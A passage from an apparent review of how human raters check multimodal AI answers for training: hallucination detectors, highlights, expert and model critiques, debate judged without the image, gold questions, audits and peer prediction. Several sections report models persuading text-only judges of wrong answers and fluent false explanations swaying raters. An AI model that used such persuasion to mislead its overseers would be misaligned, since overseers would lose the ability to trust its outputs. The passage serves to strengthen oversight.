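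The same detectors did far better on planted errors. When Wang and colleagues had another model insert errors into the corrected captions, the best recall rose to 0.70 and the best F1 to 0.66, even though they had removed the planted errors that a language model could find from the text alone. Detectors ranked in almost the same order on both kinds of error, so planted errors are useful for choosing a detector but unreliable for estimating how many real errors it will mark.

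Finding a faulty sentence is easier than finding the faulty words in it. In *HalDec-Bench*, Gemini-3-Pro detected faulty sentences with an average area under the curve, the measure used in the fracture study, of 0.798 across captions by eight models. In a separate test, the researchers told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to locate it. The best model, Meta's Llama-4, had an average precision of 0.24. That test didn't include the strongest sentence-level detectors, so newer models may do better.

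In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues had one model list suspect phrases and a second review each one, which raised F1 to 0.45, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4o. Both systems also received a detailed, human-written description of the image. GPT-4o scored 0.27 with that description alone, so most of its success came from comparing two texts. A developer who had such a description for every image could simply show it to the raters. Wada and colleagues add that their system often marks too little, possibly because the reviewing model is too cautious.

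People also disagree about which words to mark. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report a competition in which 27 teams tried to predict the annotations that Mickus and colleagues had collected in four languages. Each system estimated how likely annotators were to mark each character in an answer as hallucinated. The best average correlation with the annotators was 0.58. The best average overlap was 0.51, where overlap is the number of characters marked by both the system and the annotators divided by the number marked by either.

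In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found that 80 to 86 percent of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators had marked correct details that accompanied an error, or a correctly named place that the photo didn't prove. No detector can match all three annotators when they disagree this much. A developer therefore has to decide whether to highlight anything that one careful person would question or only what most people would call an error.

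| Study | Material | Source of the labels | Best result for marking words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Answers of about ten words | Two models, with people reviewing disagreements | F1 0.71 |
| Vázquez and colleagues | Answers in four languages | Three annotators per answer | Overlap 0.51 |
| Wada and colleagues | Image descriptions, each with a human-written reference | 211 annotators in total | F1 0.45 |
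| *HalDec-Bench* | Sentences known to contain an error | Crowd workers, then reviewers | Average precision 0.24 |
| Wang and colleagues, *DetailVerifyBench* | Captions of over 200 words | Professional annotators' corrections | F1 0.13 |

The scores use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. They also come only from images, so they don't show how well models can mark errors in answers about audio or video.

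### Which errors detectors miss

Detectors miss some kinds of error more than others. In *HalDec-Bench*, they were poor at detecting wrong directions and numbers. In *DetailVerifyBench*, errors in spatial relations were the most common and among the hardest to find. Detectors also tended to miss false mentions of objects that would normally be present. For example, most missed a caption's false mention of a Safari icon in the row of apps on a Mac screen.

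Number errors aren't always hard to find, as Shi and colleagues found that detectors did especially well on answers to counting questions. Those answers are short, and it is clear from the question that the number needs checking, whereas a number can appear anywhere in a long caption.

Detectors in *HalDec-Bench* gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct. Readers tracked by de Langis and colleagues skipped more words near the end, so people and detectors might each catch some errors that the other misses.

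Detectors are also worse at finding errors made by stronger models, particularly their own errors. Gemini-3-Pro's area under the curve was 0.85 for captions by ShareGPT, an older model, but 0.54 for its own captions, where guessing would give 0.50. A developer should therefore avoid using the same model to write answers and to highlight errors in them.

### When highlights improve accuracy

Highlights can help raters find marked errors and make them less likely to find the rest. The overall effect depends on four quantities:

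- *r* is the detector's recall, here the share of errors that it marks.
- *h* is the chance that a rater finds a marked error.
- *u* is the chance that a rater with highlights finds an unmarked error.
- *b* is the chance that a rater without highlights finds an error.

Highlights increase the share of errors that raters find when

$$rh + (1-r)u > b$$

If *h* is greater than *u*, this is the same as

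$$r > \frac{b-u}{h-u}$$

Suppose raters find 65 percent of errors without help. With highlights, they find 95 percent of marked errors but only 40 percent of unmarked ones. Highlights then help raters find more errors overall only if their recall, the share of errors they mark, exceeds 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45.

| Detector's recall | Errors found with highlights | Errors found without |
|---:|---:|---:|
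| 0.16 | 48.8% | 65% |
| 0.30 | 56.5% | 65% |
| 0.45 | 64.8% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 78.5% | 65% |

Under these assumptions, a detector with the best recall on real errors in *DetailVerifyBench* would make raters worse, while one with the best recall on planted errors would make them much better. A developer who tested a detector only on planted errors could therefore adopt one that makes raters worse. This comparison is approximate because the benchmark counts words, and marking part of a wrong phrase may be enough to alert a rater.

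The threshold depends heavily on *u*. If raters found 60 percent of unmarked errors, the threshold would fall from 0.45 to 0.14, and a recall of 0.16 would just exceed it. If highlights did not affect how carefully raters checked the remaining text, any detector that marked some errors would help.

The threshold also tends to be lower when raters find few errors unaided, as they might with a long video. If *b* is 0.25, *u* is 0.15 and *h* is 0.80, the threshold is about 0.15. But *h* is unlikely to be that high unless the rater also gets the relevant clip, because a highlighted claim about an hour of video may still take an hour to check.

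Blind and low-vision people in the study by Chen, Iyer and Pavel also caught few errors from a single description, so relying on the summary of where models disagreed could not make them much less accurate. It could reduce accuracy more for a sighted rater who has the photo in view.

The condition does not account for false alarms. The highest precision on real errors in *DetailVerifyBench* was 0.16, so even in the best case about five out of six marked words contained no error. Raters might waste time on these false alarms. They might also learn to ignore the marks, which would lower *h*, or reject true claims without looking, which would produce labels that penalise grounded answers.

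A developer can often raise recall by accepting more false alarms. Ehsan and colleagues had five models mark the same answers and kept the characters that at least two models marked. By their counts, those characters made up 5 percent of the text and contained about 30 percent of the annotators' marks. Keeping every character that any model marked would have covered about 55 percent of the annotators' marks, enough to pass the 0.45 threshold in the example, but would have highlighted 17 percent of the text. Ehsan and colleagues found that requiring two models matched the annotators better overall, but a developer whose raters tend to skip unmarked text might still prefer to require only one.

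### How highlights can lead raters to miss errors

Raters may treat unmarked text as already checked, so an answer with no highlights may seem safe to approve without opening the image. In the SHROOM-Visions competition, systems left 31 to 46 percent of answers unmarked, depending on the language, but annotators found nothing to mark in only 16 to 26 percent. Vázquez and colleagues note that the competition's scores didn't directly measure whether a system was right to leave an answer unmarked.

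Even conscientious raters may miss a larger share of unmarked errors because those errors become rarer. Suppose 10 out of 100 claims are false, and a detector marks seven of the false claims and seven true ones. The other 86 claims contain three errors, so the error rate in the unmarked text is 3.5 percent instead of 10 percent. A better detector could therefore lower *u* through the prevalence effect, although it would also leave fewer errors unmarked.

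Highlighting changes which errors reach the training data. With a detector recall of 0.70 and the other values from the main example, raters miss 21.5 percent of errors instead of 35 percent. But errors that the detector didn't mark make up 84 percent of the missed errors, compared with 30 percent when raters work without highlights. Adding raters won't catch these errors if they all see the same highlights and skip the same unmarked text.

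A reward model trained on these labels would learn to penalise the errors that the detector finds and would miss many of the others. Training the answering model with it could then make the remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose the detector would have marked 70 of every 100 original errors, and training eliminates 80 percent of those and none of the other 30. Then 14 detectable and 30 undetectable errors remain, so the detector's recall on the new answers is 14/44, or about 0.32. That is below the threshold of 0.45, so highlighting that helped raters before training would now make them less accurate.

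Developers can test for this by giving raters answers with planted errors and showing highlights to only some of the raters. The developers, not the detector, should choose which planted errors to highlight, and they should leave some unmarked. The results would let them estimate *h*, *u* and *b*. They would have to measure the detector's recall on a separate sample of the current model's real errors, because detectors find planted errors much more easily. They would also need to measure recall again after each round of training.

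## Critiques written by people and by models

A critique of description B might read, "Nothing is leaning against the lamp post, so delete the bicycle." This gives the rater a conclusion they can accept without looking at the photo, which a highlight on the word "bicycle" does not.

Developers can have a person criticise an answer that a model drafted. The person doesn't have to write the answer but still has to check it. Developers can also have a model criticise an answer before a person judges it. A good model-written critique helps the rater find errors faster, but a rater who trusts it may not check the answer at all.

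### Experts who criticise a model's captions

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, had experts criticise model-written captions of short videos. They call the method CHAI, for Critique-based Human–AI Oversight. The clips last about six seconds, and each has separate captions for its subject, scene, motion, spatial arrangement and camera work. The process has six steps:

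1. Experts label visual features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake and shifts of focus.
2. A model uses the labels to draft a caption.
3. An expert compares the draft with the video and writes a critique, which explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption to follow the critique.
5. The expert revises the critique until the new caption is accurate.
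6. A reviewer checks the critique and the caption, and corrects any remaining errors.

More than 600 people applied, and Cen and colleagues recruited only those with experience in film-making, motion design or similar work. Applicants took six rounds of multiple-choice exams covering over 150 videos. The researchers selected the top 3 percent, or about 18 people, which is consistent with the 20 or so who later wrote critiques. About eight of those became reviewers. New annotators typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy, which was the project's largest cost.

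An annotator earns $30 for a set of ten videos, plus $5 for at least 90 percent accuracy on every task, and loses $5 to $15 if accuracy on any task falls to 70 percent or lower. The reviewer earns $15 for the set if the annotator did well and up to $35 if the annotator did badly. The two payments always total $50, so the reviewer gains whatever the annotator loses. This gives reviewers a reason to look hard for mistakes, but also to report ones that aren't there. Annotators can appeal, and managers check some of the reviewers' work.

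Annotators spent about 15 minutes on each video. Playing a six-second clip takes little of that time, so they spent nearly all of it examining details, deciding and writing. Spatial captions took longest, at five minutes, and needed the most rounds of criticism. Both people and models confused a person's left with the left of the frame.

In a pilot, untrained crowd workers also took 15 minutes per video to write captions from scratch, but their captions averaged 110 words, compared with 405 for CHAI. Cen and colleagues describe CHAI as shifting effort from writing to verification. The saving would be proportionally smaller for a half-hour video, because the expert would have to watch it regardless of who wrote the draft. CHAI's 15 minutes may also leave out the labelling, which experts did on a separate platform.

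The project's best annotators rated samples of the captions from 1 to 5. Crowd workers' captions averaged 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the finished captions 5.0. The perfect average is unsurprising because annotators and reviewers had revised those captions until they found nothing left to correct. Cen and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate and efficient than editing captions by hand, as the *RLHF-V* annotators did. However, the ratings compare captions of different videos by people with different training. A fairer test would have equally skilled annotators either criticise or edit the same drafts.

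Polished drafts can be tiring to check. Annotators for *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) corrected model-written captions of complex images, and the finished captions averaged 770 words. They found the drafts surprisingly sophisticated and in little need of restructuring, but reported trouble staying vigilant and checking fine details. Subtle preposition errors and mistakes about blurred or partly hidden objects were common. An annotator who stops looking can always report that a caption needs no changes, and the CHAI process depends on reviewers to catch this.

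### How much careful critiques add to training

Cen and colleagues tested how much critique quality matters by training an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with several versions of the critiques. They then measured how often the model scored a corrected caption above the original draft (guessing would give 50 percent).

| Critiques used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro without the video | 44.5% |
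| Experts' critiques with false points added | 47.1% |
| Experts' critiques with some corrections removed | 56.6% |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro with the video | 62.0% |
| Experts' critiques that identify errors but don't give the fix | 67.2% |
| Experts' critiques before review | 73.1% |
| Experts' critiques after review | 89.8% |

Before this training, the model chose the corrected caption over the flawed draft only 38.4 percent of the time. Training it only to write the corrected captions raised that rate to 50.9 percent. Adding reviewed critiques and labels showing which caption was better made a very large difference.

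False critiques did almost as much harm as critiques by a model that wasn't given the video. Reviewing the critiques cut the share of wrong choices from 26.9 to 10.2 percent, even though highly selected experts had written them. Ordinary annotators might leave more errors for reviewers to find, but reviewers who could correct those errors would also be harder to recruit.

The table probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. The test captions went through the same review as the best training data, which gave reviewed critiques an advantage. Cen and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to damage the experts' critiques in three controlled ways, and people's own mistakes may have different effects. The trained model may also have learned to recognise the style of a rewritten caption. Li and colleagues found that text-only reward models could predict most of the *RLHF-V* labels, and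 this comparison did not include a reward model trained without the videos.

### When a model writes the critique

Research on model-written critiques began with text. OpenAI researchers studied critiques of summaries in 2022 and introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in other models' output, in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes results from this line of work as promising but mixed. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. It also faced a trade-off between catching more problems and inventing fewer.

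*ImagenWorld* (2026) used checklists to collect critiques of generated images. A model listed possible faults in each image, and 22 annotators ticked the ones they agreed with or added their own. They spent 30 to 90 seconds on each image. Ticking a listed fault takes less effort than describing a new one or drawing a box around it, so annotators may have recorded the listed faults more reliably than those the model missed.

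A model can only criticise errors it notices. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers to 600 questions about images. People checked that each error was subtle but serious enough to deserve a lower score. Four leading models from early 2026 then judged the answers. When they scored one answer at a time, they gave the flawed version the same score as the original in 25 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. When they compared the two versions directly, they failed to choose the original in 12 to 23 percent.

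The models missed fewer errors when scoring single answers if they were told which aspects to assess, but a general scoring guide often made them miss more. The models also wrote justifications, a form of critique, which sometimes mentioned an error that hadn't changed the score. Counting those cases as detected improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed errors were absent from the critiques too, and a rater who relied on the critiques would also have missed them.

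Some of the altered answers turned out to be paraphrases or other versions that didn't deserve a lower score, but the models reacted to these changes too. In direct comparisons, the harmless changes left the verdict unaffected only 12 to 23 percent of the time, the same range as for real errors, so a model's preference for the original was weak evidence that the other answer contained a mistake. Reviewers may have overlooked small flaws in some of the paraphrases, but a rater should still expect many false alarms from a model that compares two similar answers and has to explain its choice.

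### Pointers and testimony

A rater can use a critique as a pointer, by looking at the lamp post to see whether a bicycle is there, or as testimony, by believing the critique and marking description B down without looking.

Suppose a critique correctly identifies the false description with probability *c*, and otherwise criticises the true one. A rater who believes every critique picks the false description with probability 1 − *c*. Now suppose a rater looks at whatever the critique mentions. If the critique is right, the rater still overlooks the error 5 percent of the time. If it is wrong, the rater discovers this and falls back on unaided judgement, which favoured the false answer 58 percent of the time in the earlier example with a checking rate of 20 percent. The false description then wins with probability

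$$P = 0.05c + 0.58(1-c)$$

| How often critiques are right | False answer wins if the rater believes them | False answer wins if the rater checks them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 30% | 70% | 42% |

A rater who trusts a very good critic is as accurate as one who checks the image, audio or video, and faster. But if the critic is that good, the developer could use its verdicts directly and not pay a rater. With a weaker critic, checking prevents many of the mistakes that raters would make by trusting it. Adding raters doesn't help if they all trust the same critique.

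A rater who believes a critique without looking at the photo can also be swayed by fluent writing in the critique, just as they could be by a fluent answer, because they can judge the critique only by how plausible and confident it sounds. The model judges tested by Cai and colleagues had a similar weakness, since they rejected fewer wrong answers when those answers came with a plausible explanation. Only checking the evidence gives the rater a reason to prefer a plain, true answer to a well-written, false one.

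The time a rater needs to check a critique depends on what it claims. Confirming "The dog at 0:42 is black, not brown" takes seconds, while confirming "No cat crosses the street at any point in the film" requires watching the whole film. Critiques of hallucinated objects and events are usually claims that something is absent, so in long recordings they are the critiques raters have the strongest reason to accept without checking.

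### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether raters do better with an AI system's evidence or with its conclusions. The raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of up to 50 attempts that reached the most common verdict.

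The assistant judged 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of raters. The researchers therefore concentrated on these sentences, where people could still improve on the assistant's accuracy.

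Ten separate groups of about 72 people each did a different version of the task. One group worked without help, and the others received different parts of the assistant's output. On the difficult sentences, unaided raters averaged 69.3 percent. Those who received search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, averaged 73.3 percent. This was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement.

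Showing raters quotations but not the assistant's verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, no worse than the 61.5 percent without help. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to between 84 and 86 percent when the assistant was right, but significantly lowered it when the assistant was wrong. The assistant was right about only three fifths of these sentences, so a loss of about 21 points on the rest would cancel out a 14-point gain on those.

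Showing raters the assistant's verdict might help more than it hurts on easier sentences, where the assistant was nearly always right. But raters add little on those sentences, because the developer can accept the assistant's verdict. Jain and colleagues used the verdict when the assistant was confident and a majority vote of raters when it wasn't. This method was right 89.3 percent of the time with unaided raters and 91.3 percent with raters who had the quotations.

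In a later round, after raters had gained experience, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Unaided raters judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly. Showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who tests an aid on new raters may therefore need to test it again after they have practised.

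These results support using critiques as pointers, but they come from work on text. The quotations were usually a couple of sentences long, and software guaranteed that they matched the web page, so a rater could check one in a few seconds. A short video clip would take longer to check, so the benefit might be smaller for video.

### When people have only an explanation

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge a model's answer about an image when they can't check its explanation against the image. Participants read only the question, the answer and the explanation, then said whether the answer was right or that they were unsure. Half of the 100 answers were wrong. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct judgement and lost 10 cents of their bonus for each mistake.

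Even so, they accepted 60.7 percent of the wrong answers. In a follow-up study, participants judged each answer before and after reading the explanation. The explanations made them much more willing to decide. Between 63 and 86 percent of responses were "unsure" beforehand, depending on the group, and only 17 to 38 percent were afterwards. Accuracy among those who decided barely changed, averaging about 59 percent before the explanation and 60 percent after it.

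He and colleagues added a score for the quality of each explanation. A language model turned the explanation into yes/no questions about visual details, and a model given the image answered them. The score combined the share of details that model confirmed with a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other answers. With this score, people accepted 45.3 percent of the wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from 59.1 to 70.2 percent, not counting "unsure" responses.

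Part of that drop may have come from general caution. A random score also reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted, to 50.7 percent, but it made them reject more of the correct ones. The real score reduced both kinds of mistake. People accepted 45.3 percent of wrong answers when they saw a list of the details the model could and couldn't confirm, compared with 58.7 percent when they saw the share of details confirmed as a number.

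The list would probably be even more useful to a rater who has the image, because they could look for each unconfirmed detail. The participants in this study had to trust the model's checks. Experts judged 95 percent of a sample of those checks correct, but the checks covered only single details in still images.

### Debate before a judge without the image

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Supporters hope that each model will expose the other's mistakes, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still choose correctly.

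In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of vision models debate questions on which they disagreed. A text-only model judged each debate from their arguments and their descriptions of the image. The weakest vision model was right in 30.7 percent of its disputes, while the judge was right in 59.3 percent of them after two rounds of debate. For disputes involving the strongest vision model, the figures were 55.0 percent for the model and 60.5 percent for the judge.

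That is an improvement, but not far above guessing, since a coin toss between two models that disagree about a yes/no question would be right half the time. Results were worse when a single model tried to persuade the judge and answered the judge's questions. In that setup, every model except the strongest persuaded the judge more often than it was right.

The judge was also instructed to treat more detailed arguments as more credible, although it could not check whether the details were true. It could detect contradictions between a model's argument and that model's own description of the image, but a model that invented a consistent scene would pass this test. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

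In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had model judges answer questions about articles they couldn't read. Debaters could quote from the article, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Most judges were more accurate with a debate than without one, but every judge did best when it could read the article. On the study's image questions, the judge could see the image, and debate made no significant difference compared with answering directly.

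Kenton and colleagues also tested a single adviser that chose which answer to defend. Judges were about as likely to be persuaded when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

All the judges in these two studies were models, and people may respond differently. One of the ten versions Jain and colleagues tested was a one-round debate, in which raters received two opposing arguments about the same sentence. The debate neither improved accuracy nor led people to trust the assistant too much, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored it.

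### Measuring whether raters check a critique

A developer can test how raters use critiques by planting false ones. Suppose the dog at 0:42 in a video is brown, and a critique of a correct answer claims it is black. A rater who plays that moment should reject the critique, while one who believes the critique will mark the correct answer down. As with planted errors, the developer could use playback logs to identify raters who never opened the clip.

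The same test could compare different ways of writing critiques. One group of raters could receive "The dog is black, not brown", and another the question "What colour is the dog at 0:42?" with a link to the clip. The question directs raters to the same evidence without giving them a conclusion. If raters given the question open the clip more often and make fewer mistakes, the developer should withhold the model's verdict, at least until raters have recorded their own.

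Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that people rely less on AI advice when they have to make an initial decision before seeing it. But with a long video, asking for a decision too early could backfire, because the rater may not have found the evidence yet. It would be better to show the rater the relevant clip, ask for a judgement, and then reveal the model's critique.

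## Spot-checks and second reviews

Highlights, clips and critiques can make checking cheaper, but a rater can still skip it. Developers therefore test raters and have other people go over their work, in four main ways:

- An attention check is an easy item that catches people who aren't paying attention, such as a choice between a sensible answer and a nonsensical one.
- A planted error is a mistake in an ordinary-looking answer, which a rater should be able to find only by inspecting the evidence.
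- A spot-check, or audit, is a careful second inspection of a sample of a rater's finished work.
- A full review is a second inspection of every item, as the reviewers for CHAI and *HalDec-Bench* carried out.

### Passing the test without opening the video

Suppose a rater compares 20 pairs of answers about half-hour videos, and one pair is an attention check in which one answer consists of random words. The rater can reject that answer after reading a few words, so someone who never watches the videos and judges the other 19 pairs on their wording will still pass the check.

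Broukhim and colleagues used this kind of check, but in their follow-up experiment it didn't screen out the listeners who hardly varied their scores.

Researchers who study sound quality put the attention check inside the recording. In the toolkit described in *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (2023), a synthetic voice interrupts a clip and tells the listener which score to give. The toolkit also includes gold questions, which look like ordinary items but have a known answer because the clip's quality is obviously excellent or bad. *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (2020) used one attention check and one gold question for every 12 ordinary clips. The researchers discarded 52 of 288 submissions because the listener failed one of these items or misused their headphones.

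Checking whether raters heard a voice at 17:40 in a half-hour video would catch those who played only the first minute. It would also wrongly flag careful raters who skipped straight to the passage that decides the claim, and it would miss those who let the video play while doing something else.

Raters can use a shortcut to pass even gold questions. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated video clips at three levels of compression. A score of 0 means no visible difference, and a negative score means the clip looked worse. In theory, the middle level should look the same as video with no loss.

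| Gold clips used to screen workers | Lowest compression | Middle | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.74 | −1.60 | −1.62 |
| Original set | −0.02 | −1.92 | −2.01 |
| New set | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

Workers who passed the original gold questions still marked the middle compression level down by almost two points, for damage they should not have been able to see. They may have read the level from the file's metadata. The researchers recommend gold clips whose metadata doesn't match the expected answer. Their new gold set screened out 38.8 percent of submissions, and the remaining workers passed further hidden gold questions 97.5 percent of the time. At that rejection rate, a developer has to collect about 1.6 submissions for each one it keeps, which is expensive if every submission includes a long video.

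In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues compared gold questions with obvious attention checks. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two written responses in nine pairs. Half of the people saw two of the pairs with an instruction to pick a particular response, which made them obvious checks, and the other half saw the same two pairs without the instruction, as gold questions. Among people given the gold questions, those who got both right were 92.2 percent accurate on the other seven pairs, and the rest were 81.1 percent accurate. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent.

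The ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones slightly better, but a gap four points wider is weak evidence with 45 people per group. It also doesn't show that the questions made anyone more careful.

Liu and colleagues recommend gold questions whose answers are certain and that look like the rest of the work. They chose theirs from the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. This could fail with images and video, because a reward model can be confident from the wording alone, and a rater could then pass by judging only the wording. A developer can test for this by giving the candidate questions to people who can't see the images or video and dropping any they answer correctly.

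Some projects repeat items to see whether raters give the same answer twice. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) used five repeated videos along with five gold ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring raters' self-consistency because the usual industry method, comparing raters with experts, can require many samples when the labels are preferences. But repeats can't replace planted errors, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would still be consistent.

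### When checking pays

An audit can also give raters a reason to check. Suppose a rater loses money whenever an audit finds a wrong label. Checking then pays if

$$s \times e \times L > k$$

where *s* is the audit rate, *e* is the chance that an unchecked label is wrong, *L* is the penalty and *k* is the cost of checking. At $12 an hour, a one-minute check costs the rater $0.20 in time. If half of unchecked labels are wrong and the penalty is $2, the developer has to audit at least 0.20/(0.5 × 2), or 20 percent, of the labels. A ten-minute check costs $2, so the same penalty would require an audit rate of 200 percent, which is impossible.

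| Penalty | Audit rate needed for a one-minute check | For a ten-minute check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | 20% | 200% |
| $5 | 8% | 80% |
| $20 | 2% | 20% |

The developer can raise the penalty or shorten the check. If a retrieved clip cuts the check from ten minutes to one, the required audit rate returns to 20 percent. The required rate is higher when unchecked labels are usually right. If only a fifth of them are wrong, a one-minute check with a $2 penalty requires an audit rate of 50 percent.

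The formula assumes that checking removes all mistakes. If raters who check are still wrong 10 percent of the time, checking lowers the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points instead of 50, and the audit rate rises from 20 percent to 25 percent.

A $20 penalty equals 100 minutes of pay. Developers usually can't charge a rater for bad work, so in practice the most a rater can lose is a bonus, the fee or future work. *Double or Nothing* (2014) tested payment schemes that use a small bonus to create a large penalty. Workers judged whether each of 21 bridge photos showed the Golden Gate Bridge, and their answers to three gold questions determined the bonus. In one scheme, the bonus started at 5.9 cents. A confident right answer multiplied it by 1.5, skipping a question left it unchanged, and a confident wrong answer reduced it to zero.

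Three confident right answers therefore earned 19.9 cents, and a single confident mistake cost all of it. Under the simpler scheme used for comparison, which paid 5 cents per right answer, a mistake cost 5 cents. The multiplying scheme also discourages guessing, because a worker with a 50 percent chance of being right would multiply the bonus by 0.75 on average and do better by skipping. For video, this would give a rater who hasn't watched the film a reason to say so instead of guessing.

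Raters can also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues modelled a rater who receives a bonus for passing a check on *n* gold questions. As *n* grows, the test measures effort more precisely, so a rater can do just enough to pass with less risk of failing. If the developer adjusts the test to keep effort at the desired level, luck's effect on the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Doubling the number of gold questions from 50 to 100 would reduce that effect by about a third. If effort were fixed, the effect would shrink exponentially as *n* grows.

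A test of audits on long videos could borrow the design of *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Workers judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical or slightly different. Some were paid $0.50 plus a $1 bonus if they got 80 percent right, while others were paid $1.50 regardless of accuracy. Comparing these groups separates the effect of tying pay to accuracy from the effect of higher pay. Half the pairs were identical, so a worker who guessed at random had a 0.6 percent chance of earning the bonus.

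### Paying raters to agree with each other

Audits are expensive because someone has to watch the video again. Peer prediction avoids this by paying raters according to how their answers compare with other raters' answers. In the simplest version, a rater earns money for each match. If everyone else checks the evidence, checking is the best way to match them.

If nobody else checks, however, the best way to match them is to use the same shortcut. In the earlier model of one comparison, raters who check pick the true answer 90 percent of the time, and raters who go by the wording pick the fluent, false one 70 percent of the time. Two raters then match as follows:

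| | Other rater checks | Other rater goes by wording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rater checks | 82% | 34% |
| Rater goes by wording | 34% | 58% |

A rater in a careless group who started checking would match the others less often. Careful groups still match more often than careless ones in this example, so everyone might choose to check if checking were easy. But if wording swayed raters 95 percent of the time, careless groups would match about 90 percent of the time, earning more than careful groups while doing less work.

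Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved a general version of this result. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays and can coordinate on length or formatting after a quick glance. The proof covers any payment rule that relies only on raters' reports and doesn't require advance knowledge of how raters' observations are related. For every such rule, there are situations in which all the raters would be better off coordinating on a feature they can judge at a glance than reporting honestly.

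They then compared two ways of adding audits. Both pay raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on audited items. For the other items, one pays for agreement with other raters (peer prediction), and the other pays a fixed amount. The fixed payment needs no more audits than peer prediction, and often fewer, under conditions that all the peer prediction methods they examined met. This is because audits with a fixed payment only have to make checking worthwhile for one rater at a time, whereas audits with peer prediction also have to outweigh the reward for joining a careless group.

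Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, argue that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues kept the payments fixed, although larger payments would allow fewer audits. They also assumed that all raters who make no effort notice exactly the same thing. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, these raters answered at random instead. When raters made a fairly high effort, paying them for matching each other's answers motivated them about as well as auditing more than 60 percent of the tasks. It worked much less well when effort was low, because other raters' answers were too noisy to be a useful standard.

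The more realistic assumption depends on the shortcut raters take. Raters who skip a video and guess would resemble those in the simulations, while raters who all prefer the more fluent answer would be closer to those in the proof. Xu and colleagues give the example of people who judge AI answers by how authoritative they sound, and warn that labels from such raters may encourage hallucinations. Audits are therefore the safer choice for answers that are easy to read and hard to check, at least until developers know how much their raters rely on wording.

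### How many items to audit

A developer may also audit to find out how good a rater's labels are. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong label is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This reaches 95 percent at *n* = 59. Auditing 59 items takes about an hour at one minute per item and almost ten hours at ten minutes per item. The developer has to repeat the audit for every rater, so at ten minutes per item, auditing 50 raters would take about 490 hours.

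A developer can't tell from one error how common errors are. An auditor would need to check about 460 items to estimate an error rate of around 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. At ten minutes per item, that would take 76 hours. The developer can reduce the checking needed per rater by pooling the work of many raters, but then learns only their average error rate.

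*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined a sample with a full review. The researchers built questions about videos lasting one to nine hours and marked a clip that answers each question. To test whether the clip was enough, two annotators judged each of 577 sampled questions, and 96.9 percent were answerable. To check whether any other part of the video also answered the question, annotators judged every two-minute window of the test videos. Of the windows outside the marked evidence, 97.1 percent did not answer the question.

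An 86-minute video has 43 such windows. If the remaining 2.9 percent were spread evenly, each question about the video would have about one other window that answered it. Reviewers can estimate how common these windows are from a sample, but they need to review a whole video to establish that it has none.

### Fewer raters where a model is confident

Broukhim and colleagues suggest using a model judge to decide how many people should rate each pair. The judge scores both responses several times, and the gap between the two average scores indicates how clearly it rates one above the other. Human raters tended to agree with each other when this gap was wide. The correlation was modest, between 0.23 and 0.40 across three model families and both media.

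The researchers divided the prompts into fifths by the size of this gap. They then measured how often a single human rating, drawn at random, matched the winner chosen by the full panel of 8 to 10 people.

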